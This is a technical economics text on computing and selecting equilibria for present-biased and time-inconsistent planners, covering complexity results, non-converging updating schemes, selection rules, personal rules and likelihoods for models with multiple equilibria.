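Suppose a problem has 100 states, 5 actions and 1,000 dates. At each date, for each state and action, backward induction averages the value of the next state over its 100 possibilities. That takes 50,000 multiplications per date and 50 million in all. A quasi-hyperbolic planner needs two tables of values at each date, W to choose the action and V to pass back to the previous self, but both use the same averages. Solving this planner's problem therefore takes about as much computation as solving an exponential planner's.

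Under general discounting, two tables are not enough, because V depends on how far off the evaluating self is. The method needs a separate table for each date t and each delay k from an earlier self:

V(s, t, k) = w(k) × reward at date t + average of V(s′, t+1, k+1),

where w(k) is the weight at delay k and s′ is the next state. The example has 500,500 such tables, which take about 5 billion multiplications. Doubling the number of dates doubles the work for a quasi-hyperbolic planner but quadruples it here. *Time-inconsistent Risk-sensitive Equilibrium for Countable-stated Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses a recursion of this kind, in which each earlier date evaluates later play again with its own discounting.

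If the discount function is an average of a few exponentials, one table for each exponential is enough. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is such an average, with weight β on the factor δ and weight 1 − β on a factor of 0, which counts only immediate rewards. An analyst could avoid the quadratic growth in computation by approximating a hyperbola with several exponentials, but a small error in the weights can change the predicted behaviour when options are nearly tied.

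### Very distant deadlines

Gan and colleagues also studied how hard it is to decide whether some solution begins with a given action in their open-ended problems with changing discount factors. They asked only about the first action because a complete policy might be too long to write down.

They prove that this question is EXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time method, so this question has none either. The result holds even if the discount factor stays at γ until date T and is 0 from then on.

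The proof depends on the problem's description recording T in binary, where a million takes 20 digits and each further digit doubles the largest date that fits. Gan and colleagues' algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to T² times the number of states, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in T. If the description had to list the dates one by one, it would be as long as T itself, and the problem would no longer be hard.

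The difficulty also has little to do with inconsistency. Gan and colleagues start from a planner with a constant discount factor and a deadline written in binary. Shirmohammadi and colleagues had shown in 2019 that deciding whether this planner's best plan begins with a given action is EXPTIME-complete. To adapt the problem to changing discount factors, Gan and colleagues add a large reward that the planner can take in any state, followed by a heavy penalty. A self with a factor of 0 ignores the penalty and takes the reward, while earlier selves decline the reward because of the penalty. The change in the discount factor acts as the deadline, and all the selves before it agree. The proof therefore shows that a very distant deadline can make planning hard, but not that disagreement between selves makes it harder. It also does not directly cover hyperbolic discounting, in which weights depend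 on delay.

An exponential planner can find an approximate solution with little computation by ignoring distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards more than 200 steps away are together worth less than a hundred-millionth of the largest single reward. Gan and colleagues point out that this shortcut does not work for a sophisticated planner. The present self may care little about date 200, but its payoff depends on the choices of nearer selves, which depend on the choices of later selves, and so on past any cut-off.

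Their algorithm for an ε-solution instead finds a date T after which the discount factor hardly changes. It solves the problem from T onwards as if the factor were constant, then works backwards from T. The amount of computation depends on how quickly the factor settles. Suppose the factor rises towards 0.8, there are 10 states, rewards are at most 1 and ε is 0.1. With suitable constants, their proof requires the remaining change to be at most 0.00000025. T is 21 if the gap to 0.8 starts at 0.4 and halves at every date, but if the gap is 0.4/(t+1), T is about 1.6 million and T² is about 2.6 trillion.

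### Updating without a deadline

When there is no last date, the usual approach is to guess how later selves will behave, compute the current self's best response, and use that response as the next guess. If the response matches the guess, it is a stationary solution. Updating the values in this way always converges for an exponential planner, but it may not for a sophisticated one. In the example of the chore with a late fee, the guesses alternate between doing the chore at once and never doing it.

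The chore has no stationary solution without randomisation, which might explain why updating fails there, but updating also fails in an example from Cao and Wang that has exactly one softmax solution. In the example, a planner is in an unpleasant state and loses 2 per step. At each step it chooses a probability of leaving for good, and leaving for certain carries an extra penalty of 4. The discount weights are 1, 0.5, 0.4901, 0.4852 and so on, the average of exponentials with factors 0.99 and 0.01. The bonus for randomness, λ, is 0.01, which corresponds to a noise precision of 100.

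Let x be the value today's self places on still being in the unpleasant state tomorrow. Leaving is attractive if x is below −4. The following updates start from a guess of 0.

| Guess for x | Average probability of leaving | New value of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | −81.7 |
| −81.7 | 0.9999 | −3.04 |
| −3.04 | 0.0104 | −50.6 |
| −50.6 | 0.9998 | −3.04 |

The guesses settle into a cycle between about −3.04 and −50.7. If later selves are almost sure to leave, one more step in the unpleasant state does little harm, so the current self stays. If later selves will probably stay, the future looks so bad that the current self leaves. In the only solution, x is about −3.998 and the average probability of leaving is about 0.485. Updating moves the guess away from this solution even if it starts very close, because each round reverses the error's sign and multiplies its size by more than ten.

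Slower updating can help. If x moves 1 percent of the way to its new value each round, it gets from 0 to within 0.01 of the solution in about ten rounds. Cao and Wang also prove that if discounting is strong enough for the amount of noise, full updating converges and there is only one softmax solution. Noise helps because it makes each self respond gradually to its prediction. Each round multiplies their bound on the error by a number proportional to 1/λ, so the condition becomes harder to meet as noise falls. An analyst who reduces the noise to get closer to an exact solution may therefore lose the guarantee of convergence.

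Updating is reliable for some problems. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (Huang and Zhou, 2017) considers a planner who decides when to stop and collect a non-negative reward. A policy is the set of states in which the planner stops. Updating converges to a solution if impatience decreases with delay, as under hyperbolic discounting, and the first update adds no states to this set. The first update always meets this condition if the initial guess is to stop in every state.

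Without decreasing impatience, there may be no stationary solution without randomisation. In Huang and Zhou's counterexample, stopping gives 1 in a poorer state and 2 in a richer one. From the poorer state, the planner moves to the richer one with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise stays put. Suppose that the weights on the next two steps are 0.75 and 0.2, and that later weights are lower still. If the next self would stop in either state, waiting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so the current self waits. If later selves would wait for the 2, waiting is worth less than 0.95, so the current self stops. Updating therefore alternates between waiting and stopping in the poorer state, and neither is a solution.

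When the problem has a deadline, repeatedly updating the whole plan at once gives the same answer as backward induction. Huang and Zhou show that, whatever the initial guess, the first round of updates settles the last decision, the second round settles the one before it, and so on.

### Saving rules and finer grids

Having many solutions makes saving problems harder to compute. Maliar and Maliar (2005), in *Solving the Neoclassical Growth Model with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, tested an updating method on the saving problem with logarithmic utility and a known smooth solution. The method stores the saving rule at evenly spaced levels of capital, fills in the gaps with smooth curves, and updates the rule using the equation that a smooth solution must satisfy. Even when each step moved the rule only about 1 percent of the way toward the newly computed one, convergence depended on the grid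 of capital levels.

| Levels of capital in the grid | Values of β for which the method converges |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 10,000 | diverges even between 0.99 and 1.01 |

A finer grid normally makes a computed solution more accurate, but here it also allows sharper bends in the planner's decision rule. As a result, the numerical method can't separate the smooth solution from nearby rules with jumps, which satisfy a version of the same equation.

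In their later work on ruling out multiplicity, Maliar and Maliar restored convergence by using polynomials and requiring someone with no capital to save nothing. With this restriction, the method found the known solution for β from 0.05 to 3, and it also worked with a grid of 10,000 levels. They report similar success with backward induction when they required the value function to be smooth, increasing and concave. These restrictions limit the search to one kind of solution, so convergence is no evidence that the planner would follow that solution or that others don't exist.

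### Hardness results for games

A method that sometimes fails doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since a better method might exist. The nearest theoretical results concern stochastic games, in which several players' actions determine both their rewards and the next state. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding an approximate stationary solution of such a game is PPAD-complete.

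PPAD is a class of search problems in which an answer is sure to exist. Its defining problem involves an enormous network of separate paths and loops. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Researchers know of no polynomial-time method for PPAD-complete problems. Deng and colleagues also conclude that finding a stationary solution is very unlikely to be NP-hard, a standard sign of difficulty for many puzzles and scheduling problems.

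Their hardness proof uses games with a single state and no future, in which the players move at the same time. It does not apply to a person's successive selves, who move one after another. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, come closer by proving that the search remains PPAD-hard when at most one player can act in each state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves the same for two players with a discount factor of 1/2. According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025), the only stationary solution of such a game with three players can involve irrational numbers, so a computer that works with fractions can only approximate it. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves hardness for a weaker kind of solution when one of two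 players controls every change of state.

None of these proofs covers the one-person case. Their players can have entirely different rewards and each act many times, whereas one person's successive selves share the same utilities, differ only in how they weight dates, and act once each. The existence proof for randomised stationary solutions uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as does Deng and colleagues' proof, so finding such a solution looks like a similar kind of search, but this similarity does not establish that the one-person problem is hard.

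*Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) proves that planning is computationally hard in general for one person who has two biases and is aware of both. Present bias makes the planner count immediate costs b times over, and the second bias adds a penalty for quitting equal to a fraction of everything already spent. Suppose b is 2, the fraction is 1/2, and finishing a class takes an effort of 10 for a reward of 19. Finishing then feels like 19 − 20 = −1. Someone who has paid 4 for a membership would lose 2 by quitting, so they finish. Someone who has paid 1 would lose only 0.5, so they quit. The planner must therefore keep track of total spending, and the number of possible totals can double with each decision. With present bias alone, past spending doesn't matter and backward induction is fast.

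Other hardness results about individuals concern different problems. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that a single player's problems can be hard when the player forgets what it knew or did. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether removing some options would make a naive planner finish a project for a given reward. Predicting what a naive planner will do with a given set of options takes only polynomial time.

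### Finding all solutions

Suppose chance sends a planner to one of 20 copies of the Crossroads problem. Each copy has three solutions without randomisation: enter and wait, enter and take the 1, or stop at once while planning to take the 1 after entering. The planner can combine these freely across copies, so the whole problem has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, such solutions. Backward induction finds one of them almost immediately, but listing them all takes far longer.

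Even deciding whether any solution begins with a particular action can be hard for a planner with present bias alone. To see this, let β be 1/2 and δ be 1, and consider only stationary solutions without randomisation. One can then build a logical circuit from two kinds of state.

- In a switch, the planner can take 1 now or 2 in the next period. It is indifferent, so V, the long-run value to an earlier self, can be either 1 or 2.
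- A gate is connected to two other states, each with a V of 1 or 2. The planner can pay 1 and move to one of them at random, or pay 2.25 now to receive 4.25 in the next period and finish. Finishing is worth −0.125 to the acting self. Moving is worth 0 if both connected states have a V of 2, and at most −0.25 otherwise.

The planner therefore moves on from a gate only if both connected states have a V of 2, which gives the gate a V of −1 + 2 = 1. Otherwise the planner finishes, and the gate has a V of 2. If 2 stands for true and 1 for false, the gate is false exactly when both its inputs are true. This makes it a NAND gate, and any logical circuit can be built from NAND gates.

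Now let the first self choose between taking 0.75 at once and entering the circuit at its last gate. Entering is worth half of that gate's V, so the first self enters only if the gate is true. A solution in which the first self enters therefore exists exactly when some setting of the switches makes the circuit's output true. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard NP-complete problem, for which no polynomial-time method is known.

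The switches rely on ties, but a problem without a deadline doesn't need ties. Suppose δ is 0.99 and two gates are connected only to each other. The self at each gate prefers to move to the other gate if the self there would finish, and prefers to finish if the self there would move. This gives two solutions, one for each choice of which self finishes, and both selves have strict preferences in each solution. The pair can therefore replace a switch, and small changes to the rewards then don't remove the difficulty.

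### The cost of inference

Suppose an analyst tries 10,000 sets of utilities in the problem with 100 states and 1,000 dates, solving the problem again for each set on a computer that does 10 billion multiplications per second. The search takes about 50 seconds under quasi-hyperbolic discounting and about 84 minutes under general discounting. Each additional state variable with ten possible values multiplies the number of states by 10 and the work by 100.

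Without a deadline, the computing time per trial is harder to predict. Updating may converge for some utilities and cycle for others, and when it cycles, the analyst has no likelihood for those utilities. If the algorithm causes the cycling, as in Cao and Wang's example, those utilities may still describe the planner well, so discarding them would bias the inference.

Analysts often save time by starting each search from the solution for the previous trial, but this can make the answer depend on the order of the trials. In the earlier example of the drug user, both the virtuous and the addictive solution exist when the utility of using while clean is between about 1.82 and 5.5. If the analyst starts at 1 and gradually raises this utility, the computer keeps finding the virtuous solution up to 5.5. If they start at 6 and gradually lower it, the computer keeps finding the addictive solution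 down to 1.82. At a utility of 3, the model therefore predicts abstinence in the first search and drug use in the second, even though the preferences are the same. Starting each trial from several guesses can reveal the problem, but it takes longer and may still miss some solutions.

### Whether people could compute these solutions

If a solution is hard to compute, it may seem implausible that people follow it. Macroeconomists face the same objection to models in which households correctly forecast prices that depend on the distribution of wealth across the population. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) suggests that households might instead learn about prices from experience, and describes reinforcement learning as a promising way to model this.

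The objection is weaker for short problems, such as the term-paper example, where the sophisticated student needs only three comparisons. Hardness results also concern the worst cases, so they don't show that everyday decisions are hard. But the objection is serious for open-ended problems with many states, where the model assumes that people correctly predict their own behaviour in situations they have never faced.

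One reply is that people can learn a solution without computing it. Someone who has bought several gym memberships and let them lapse can predict the next lapse without any theory of their later selves. Learning slowly may help, as small updates do in Cao and Wang's example. However, people learn from experience only about situations they reach. In the gym example with a benefit of 40, a planner that wrongly expects to go home after buying a membership never buys one, so it never finds out that it would exercise. Its behaviour is stable but is not a solution. Learning also takes repetition, and people make some decisions, such as how much to save for retirement, only a few times.

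Another reply is that people may rely on habit, since a rule can be easy to follow even if it is hard to find. "Exercise as long as you have never skipped" requires no daily calculation. But a habit need not pass the one-action test. People may keep a habit simply because they don't reconsider it, in which case their behaviour is little evidence of whether they could gain by changing it. To explain why habits would match a solution, one needs a process that eliminates habits a self would gain by breaking.

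People might also look only a few steps ahead. This reduces the calculation, but the result can be far from the sophisticated solution. In Sarver's example, the effort of writing a paper starts at 1 and grows by half each period, with β = 1/2. If there are ten periods, the sophisticated student writes in the second, with an effort of 1.5. A student who looks three periods ahead, and treats the last period in view as the deadline, expects to write in the next period and so waits. They reason the same way each time until only three periods remain, and write in the eighth period, with an effort of about 17. A student who looks only two periods ahead writes at once, with an effort of 1.

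Kleinberg and colleagues note extensive evidence that people act more like naive planners in some settings and more like sophisticated ones in others. That evidence supports some foresight, but someone can anticipate skipping the gym without solving a game with hundreds of later selves. If an analyst assumes full sophistication when the person has only limited foresight, the inferred utilities will be distorted to fit the person's behavior. For example, the student who writes in the eighth period may appear to have a much stronger present bias than they do.

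## Rules for choosing among solutions

An analyst who wants one prediction from a problem with several solutions needs a selection rule. The table shows what four such rules pick in three earlier examples: the chore with a late fee, the drug user who is either clean or hooked, and the person who can exercise every day.

| Rule | Chore | Drug use | Daily exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of solutions with ever later deadlines | No limit exists | Addictive, if nothing special happens at the end | Never exercise |
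| Stationary policy | Do it with probability 0.11 each day | Virtuous, addictive or the randomised one in between | Depends on what counts as the state |
| Best solution for every self | None exists | Virtuous | None exists |
| Highest value that is the same after every history | Do it with probability 0.11 each day | Does not apply | Always exercise |

Economists use two further rules, smoothness and ever shorter periods, mainly in saving problems.

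### Ever later deadlines

Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2002), in *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-geometric Discounting*, keep only the stationary solutions that solutions with a deadline approach as the deadline moves further away. This works well in the saving problem with logarithmic utility and capital that lasts one period. With the earlier numbers, a consumer with one more period to come saves 19.3 percent of output. With two, three and four more periods, the shares are 24.3, 25.9 and 26.4 percent. They approach 26.7 percent, the share under the known smooth solution, so a deadline only a few periods away has little effect on saving.

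Krusell and colleagues defend the rule partly because many real problems have an end. They add that the limit leaves out rewards and punishments for past conduct, which isolates the incentives that are present with or without them, and that a single solution makes it possible to compare welfare. They compare a benevolent planner who can't bind later planners with a market of consumers who take prices as given. With the same parameter values, the market saves 33.5 percent of output and the planner 26.7 percent, and the current self is better off in the market. But they accept that if past conduct can matter, some market solutions are worse than some planned ones, so their case against intervention depends partly on the selection rule.

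The rule fails for the chore. If the planner must do it by day T, the selves on the nine days before T all wait. The self on day T − 10 would bear a burden of 10.5 by waiting and 10 by acting, so it acts if the chore is still undone. The selves on days T − 20, T − 30 and so on do the same for the same reason. Whether the planner acts today therefore depends on the remainder when T is divided by 10.

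| Deadline | Day the planner does the chore | Cost without present bias |
|---|---|---|
| Day 39 | 9 | 19.9 |
| Day 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Day 41 | 1 | 11.1 |
| Day 1,000,039 | 9 | 19.9 |

This pattern repeats forever as T grows, so it never converges to a limit. The planner must also know the deadline exactly. If it knew only that each day had a 1 percent chance of being the last, there would be no final self from which to reason back.

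Adding noise to a planner's choices can restore the limit as the deadline moves further away. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a random taste to each option, drawn from a continuous distribution, which makes a sophisticated planner's choice probabilities unique. In the chore example, suppose each self follows a softmax rule. With a noise precision of 1, the probability of doing the chore is about 0.16 on any day at least ten days before the deadline. With a precision of 10, the probability keeps fluctuating from day to day as one reasons back from the deadline.

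Even when a limit exists, it can depend on what happens at the end. In the drug example, a clean person uses on the last day, because using gives 3 and abstaining gives 1. The self on the day before expects this and also uses, as does every earlier self, so the limit is the addictive solution. If being clean after the last day brings a benefit of 5, abstaining on the last day is worth 1 + 0.45 × 5 = 3.25, so the last self abstains, and so do all the earlier ones. Any final benefit between about 4.4 and 13.3 leads to the virtuous solution, however distant the end is.

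Maliar and Maliar note that, for exponential planners, general theorems show that finite-horizon plans converge to the infinite-horizon plan as the horizon lengthens. No such theorem covers the quasi-hyperbolic growth model. In *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, Laibson and Maxted (2022) likewise say it is unknown whether backward induction converges in their saving model.

*General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (Jin and Yang, 2026) argues that a planner who decides when to stop should not stop earlier because the deadline has moved back. In its example, backward induction has the planner stop at date 2 if the horizon is 4, but at date 1 if it is 5. The paper proposes instead the latest stopping time for which, at every earlier date, some later stop up to that time is at least as good as stopping at once. This removes the anomaly, but the later stop need not be one that the later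 selves would choose. In the chore example, each self would rather do the chore tomorrow, so the proposed rule has the planner wait until the deadline, as a naive planner would. With a deadline of day 39, the self on day 0 would then bear a burden of 26.45, when acting that day would have meant a burden of only 10, so the policy fails the one-action test.

### Stationary and smooth policies

The case for stationarity is that only information bearing on present choices or payoffs should matter. As Harris and Laibson explain, this means that a self may not respond to past conduct merely because later selves will respond to it, and that all selves must use the same rule. This suits someone who decides afresh each time from their current circumstances better than someone who follows the calendar, such as a person who does their accounts on the first of the month.

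In the chore example, the only stationary solution is also the worst one for every self. Each self bears a burden of 10 under it, which is the most possible under any solution because a self can always do the chore at once. Under the cyclical solutions, the burden is lower on nine days out of ten.

The prediction also depends on what the analyst treats as part of the state. Suppose the chore takes 9.99 units of effort on every tenth day and 10 on the others. Even this small difference makes payoffs depend on the date's position in the ten-day cycle, so that position belongs to the state. All ten cyclical solutions then become stationary, and the rule can no longer select among them.

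Daily exercise has a similar ambiguity. The benefit of each session arrives the next day, so the state in a Markov decision process may include whether the person exercised yesterday. That fact has no bearing on whether exercise is worthwhile today, and an analyst could leave it out by crediting the benefit to the day of the session. Never exercising is then the only stationary solution. If the state includes whether the person exercised yesterday, another solution is to always exercise after a day of exercise and to exercise with probability 0.65 after a skipped day. Someone who follows this policy and starts by exercising never skips.

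Smoothness, the requirement that behaviour change gradually with wealth, has some empirical appeal. In one of Laibson and Maxted's examples, with annual periods and β = 0.5, an extra penny can cut a household's consumption for the year by about 40 percent. They note that economists generally regard such jumps as contrary to fact.

It is less clear whether requiring smoothness leaves only one solution. According to Maliar and Maliar, Krusell and colleagues obtained a single smooth solution by approximating the saving rule near its resting point, while Judd found that more precise versions of the same kind of method give several. A smooth rule can also be bad for the planner. In the earlier savings account example, always saving $100,000 is a smooth rule, but every self of someone who starts with $101,000 would prefer the staircase. In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's problem with a debt limit, every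 stationary solution without randomisation has a jump, so requiring smoothness excludes them all. It would also exclude Dong's bright lines, which some people may use to control an addiction.

### Ever shorter periods

In Harris and Laibson's continuous-time model, the present lasts for a random time, after which a new self takes over. Harris and Laibson let the average length of the present shrink to zero. As before, the acting self maximises βV + (1 − β)u. If utility comes from a flow of consumption, the current period's utility u shrinks with the length of the period, while the long-run value V doesn't. In the limit, all selves evaluate complete policies the same way, although each still consumes too much while it is in control.

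Harris and Laibson prove that V is then the same as that of a consistent planner with a different utility function. That planner's value is unique, so the inconsistent planner has a unique solution when returns on assets are random. As the randomness shrinks to zero, this solution approaches one solution of the problem with nonrandom returns, which Harris and Laibson propose selecting. Consumption may still drop abruptly when savings run out. The result also assumes stationarity, so it does not rule out solutions in which people respond to their own past lapses.

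Laibson and Maxted argue that this continuous-time limit is realistic as well as convenient. Experiments suggest that the psychological present lasts between minutes and days, much shorter than the one-year or one-quarter periods in most saving models. In their computations, the saving rule hardly changes as the period shrinks from about two weeks to zero. Maxted and others have since used the continuous-time version to study present-biased households.

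Frequent shocks are essential to this stability. Good and bad shocks tend to cancel out over a long period, so shocks are larger relative to average income over a short one. If they are independent, their relative size is five times as large over 1/25 of a year as over a full year. Larger relative shocks make it harder for a self to steer its successor's choice precisely. Laibson and Maxted show that without such noise, erratic solutions exist even when periods are arbitrarily short.

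The chore has no noise, and its effort comes in a single lump that doesn't shrink with the period. Shortening the period increases the number of cyclical solutions. If the planner can decide every hour and the late fee accrues hourly, waiting is worthwhile for up to 218 hours, and there are 219 cyclical solutions instead of ten.

### The best solution for the selves

Strotz advised choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. If one solution is at least as good as every other for all selves, it seems a natural choice. In the drug example, the virtuous solution has this property.

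Huang and Zhou prove that a best solution exists for a broad class of stopping problems with non-negative rewards and impatience that decreases with delay. Suppose one solution has the planner stop in fewer situations than another. Wherever only the second would stop, a self following the first prefers to wait. Earlier selves see the same choice from further away, so their decreasing impatience makes them favor waiting even more. The first solution is therefore at least as good for every self. *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time* (2017) uses the same argument in continuous time.

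This result does not cover the chore, which involves a cost, and the planner's selves disagree about which solution is best. The same conflict arises with daily exercise, where each self most wants to skip its own day and have all later selves exercise.

Even when a best solution exists, no single self can carry it out, so the rule assumes that the selves share optimistic expectations. The forum post *agents can get stuck in self distrusting equilibria* conjectures that a common identity can create this kind of trust, and gives an example in which successive selves are stuck in a stable pattern of punishing one another. A person who has relapsed many times may have good reason to expect another relapse.

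### Personal rules and forgiveness

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has suggested that people control themselves through personal rules. Someone who sees today's cigarette as a precedent for all later ones has more at stake than one cigarette. Such a rule is a solution to the game among selves in which choices depend on past conduct. Ainslie's suggestion should count as a psychological hypothesis because it concerns how people react to their own lapses.

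An example is the earlier rule for daily exercise, under which one skipped session ends all exercise. A self that has never skipped values following the rule at 47, which is −2.5 for today's session plus 5.5 × 0.9ᵈ for each later session, where d is the number of days until that session.

One objection is that a person who had skipped could forgive the lapse and start afresh. That would be worth 47 to the next self instead of 0, and later selves would gain too. No self can restart the rule alone, because one isolated session is worth −2.5. But the selves' expectations matched before the lapse, and the model does not explain why a single lapse should stop them from matching again. If today's self expects forgiveness, skipping is worth 49.5, which is more than exercising is worth, so the rule no longer works.

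Krusell and colleagues make a similar point about paying someone else to enforce a plan. When the time came to follow it, the consumer could offer the enforcer slightly more to cancel the contract.

One reply is to make the punishment pleasant for the self who carries it out. Suppose the rule is "exercise every day, but if you skip, take the next day off as well and then resume". Under this rule, skipping is worth 44.55, less than the 47 from exercising. After a skip, the next self gets 49.5 from taking the day off and then exercising daily, but only 47 from starting afresh at once, so it has no wish to cancel the punishment.

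Game theorists have studied stronger tests that allow several selves to depart from a plan together. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that consistent planning requires more than the one-action test, and analyses it with the same concept as agreements that a group would not renegotiate. Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, require that no group of selves would jointly revise the policy. This excludes behaviour sustained only by the threat of a worse path, when some alternative would be better than the threatened path. They also find that, for an important class of games, well-designed responses to lapses can make many, and sometimes all, of the original paths pass. Under the day-off rule, for example, today's self would like to skip and be forgiven, but tomorrow's self would lose its day off by agreeing.

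Kocherlakota's test in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996) is stricter in one respect. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, sets out its three requirements.

- The policy is a solution.
- It has the same value to the acting self after every history.
- No other policy that meets the first two requirements has a higher value.

The second requirement is needed because a self facing a low value would switch to the behaviour prescribed after a history with a higher value. The day-off rule fails this requirement because it is worth 47 on ordinary days and 49.5 on a day off, so a self on an ordinary day might declare that day a day off.

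One policy that passes is to exercise for certain after a day of exercise and with probability 0.65 after a skipped day. A self that skips gains 2.5 today but loses exactly 2.5 from the extra days that later selves are likely to skip. Every self gets 47 after every history, so none has a reason to reconsider. The highest possible constant value is also 47, because a higher one would require more than one session a day. In this example, forgiveness does not undermine regular exercise, although each self is indifferent between exercising and skipping.

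Kocherlakota's rule has stranger results in the chore example. A self whose turn it is to act would rather declare tomorrow the scheduled day, so the cyclical solutions all fail. Only the solution with a 0.11 probability of acting each day gives every self the same burden, and it is the worst solution for all of them. The rule also needs changing when past behaviour alters the situation, as in the drug example, where no policy can give clean and hooked selves the same value. Huang and Zhou add that refinements of this kind don't always narrow the solutions to a single value.

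Bénabou and Tirole proposed a different mechanism in 2004, in which a lapse is evidence about one's willpower. Suppose a person thinks they are equally likely to be strong-willed, and skip exercise one day in ten, or weak-willed, and skip it six days in ten. After one skipped day, their estimated probability of being strong-willed falls from 50 to 14 percent, and of exercising the next day from 65 to 47 percent. Deciding to forgive oneself doesn't remove the evidence, though forgetting the lapse or finding an excuse for it might.

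Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015) treated personal rules as solutions that depend on past saving. They found that below a certain level of wealth, there can be no rule that prevents a person from running down their assets, while richer people with the same preferences can sustain saving. A poor person close to their credit limit has little to lose by a lapse. Someone who observed only the difference in saving might wrongly attribute it to a difference in patience.

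Demand for commitment devices is weak evidence of how common personal rules are. Dean's (2022) lecture slides, *Temptation and Self Control*, list 14 studies of contracts with penalties, with sign-up rates from 11 to 73 percent. People who declined may have had an effective rule of their own, but Dean suggests they may instead have wanted flexibility or failed to foresee temptation.

### Whether any rule is neutral

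All of these rules depend on assumptions about the person. Reasoning back from a distant deadline requires a known end and a known final payoff. Stationarity requires the person to ignore dates and past lapses that don't affect their options, and selecting the best solution requires the selves to share the same optimism. A rule may be reasonable for a household with frequent income shocks but wrong for someone trying to stop smoking.

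Giving every solution the same probability isn't neutral either, because the result depends on which solutions the analyst counts. In the chore example, these could be the ten daily cycles, the 219 hourly ones or the infinitely many randomised solutions. Uniform tie-breaking has the same weakness.

Experiments could help choose between the rules. If people reason back from the end, those with 39 days for a task like the chore should behave very differently from those with 40. Personal rules could be tested by looking at how people behave after a missed day. If any missed session breaks the rule, people should exercise less after the gym closes unexpectedly for a day. If a lapse matters because it reveals weak willpower, the closure should have little effect, and choosing to skip a day should have more.

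## Turning solutions into a likelihood

For each value of the parameters, a likelihood needs one probability for each possible behaviour, and these probabilities must add up to 1. If a planner has only one solution, that solution supplies the probabilities. The chore example has ten solutions without randomisation, so the same preferences allow the planner to finish on any day from 0 to 9. If the analyst assigned probability 1 to every behaviour that some solution produces, the total would be 10.

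### Incomplete models

Economists ran into this problem when they studied games between firms or spouses. Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, gave a simple example, which de Paula (2012) works through in the survey *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*. Two players each decide whether to join a project. Staying out is worth 0. Joining costs a player an amount equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and brings a benefit of Δ if the other player joins too. The players know both costs, but the analyst doesn't.

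Both players staying out is always a solution, because joining alone is never worthwhile. If both costs are below Δ, which happens with probability Δ², both joining is also a solution. Let w be the probability that they join when both solutions exist. The analyst then sees both players join in a share wΔ² of cases. If that share is 16 percent, Δ could be anything from 0.4 to 1, for example 0.4 with w = 1 or 0.8 with w = 0.25. With more data, the analyst could estimate the share more precisely, but could not separate Δ from w.

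*Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) calls a model incomplete if it allows several outcomes even when the parameters and all the relevant circumstances are fixed, including those the analyst can't see. Such a model lacks a rule for selecting among the outcomes. A model of a sophisticated planner is incomplete in this sense when it has several solutions.

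Some facts are the same in every solution, and an analyst can build a likelihood from those alone. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Either firm may enter, but the number of entrants is always one. De Paula describes how Bresnahan and Reiss used this to study car dealers, and Berry to study airlines. In the earlier drug example, a hooked person keeps using in every stationary solution, so the analyst needs a selection rule only for the choices of clean people.

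*Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) gives another way to recover exact parameters. The analyst looks for circumstances so extreme that one player's decision is certain, whatever the other does. The other player then faces an ordinary individual choice. Long air routes come close to this. Ciliberto and Tamer found that distance makes a route much less attractive to Southwest but slightly more attractive to traditional carriers.

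For a single planner, the analyst would have to fix what the later selves do, for example by offering a binding appointment to do the chore in five days. With the earlier late fee of 1.1 a day and β = 0.5, the planner prefers the appointment to acting now exactly when the effort is above 5.5. This comparison requires no prediction about later selves, but such offers are rare outside experiments.

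### A chore finished on day 3

Suppose the analyst sees the planner finish on day 3 and knows everything about the example except the chore's effort, c. Acting now carries a burden of c, and waiting d days carries a burden of c/2 + 0.55d. A self therefore tolerates a wait of up to c/1.1 days. The cycle is one day longer than the longest wait, in whole days, that a self tolerates.

| Assumption about the solution | Probability of finishing on day 3 | Conclusion about c |
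|---|---|---|
| Any cyclical solution | Anything from 0 to 1 if c is above 3.3, otherwise 0 | Above 3.3 |
| The cyclical solution with the longest wait | 1 if c is between 3.3 and 4.4, otherwise 0 | Between 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Every cyclical solution equally likely | 1/4 for c from 3.3 to 4.4, 1/5 up to 5.5, 1/6 up to 6.6, and so on | Most likely 3.3 to 4.4, but any higher value is possible |
| Stationary randomising | q(1 − q)³, where q = 1.1/c | Most likely 4.4 |
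| The cyclical solution that acts at once | 0 for every c | None, because the observation is impossible |

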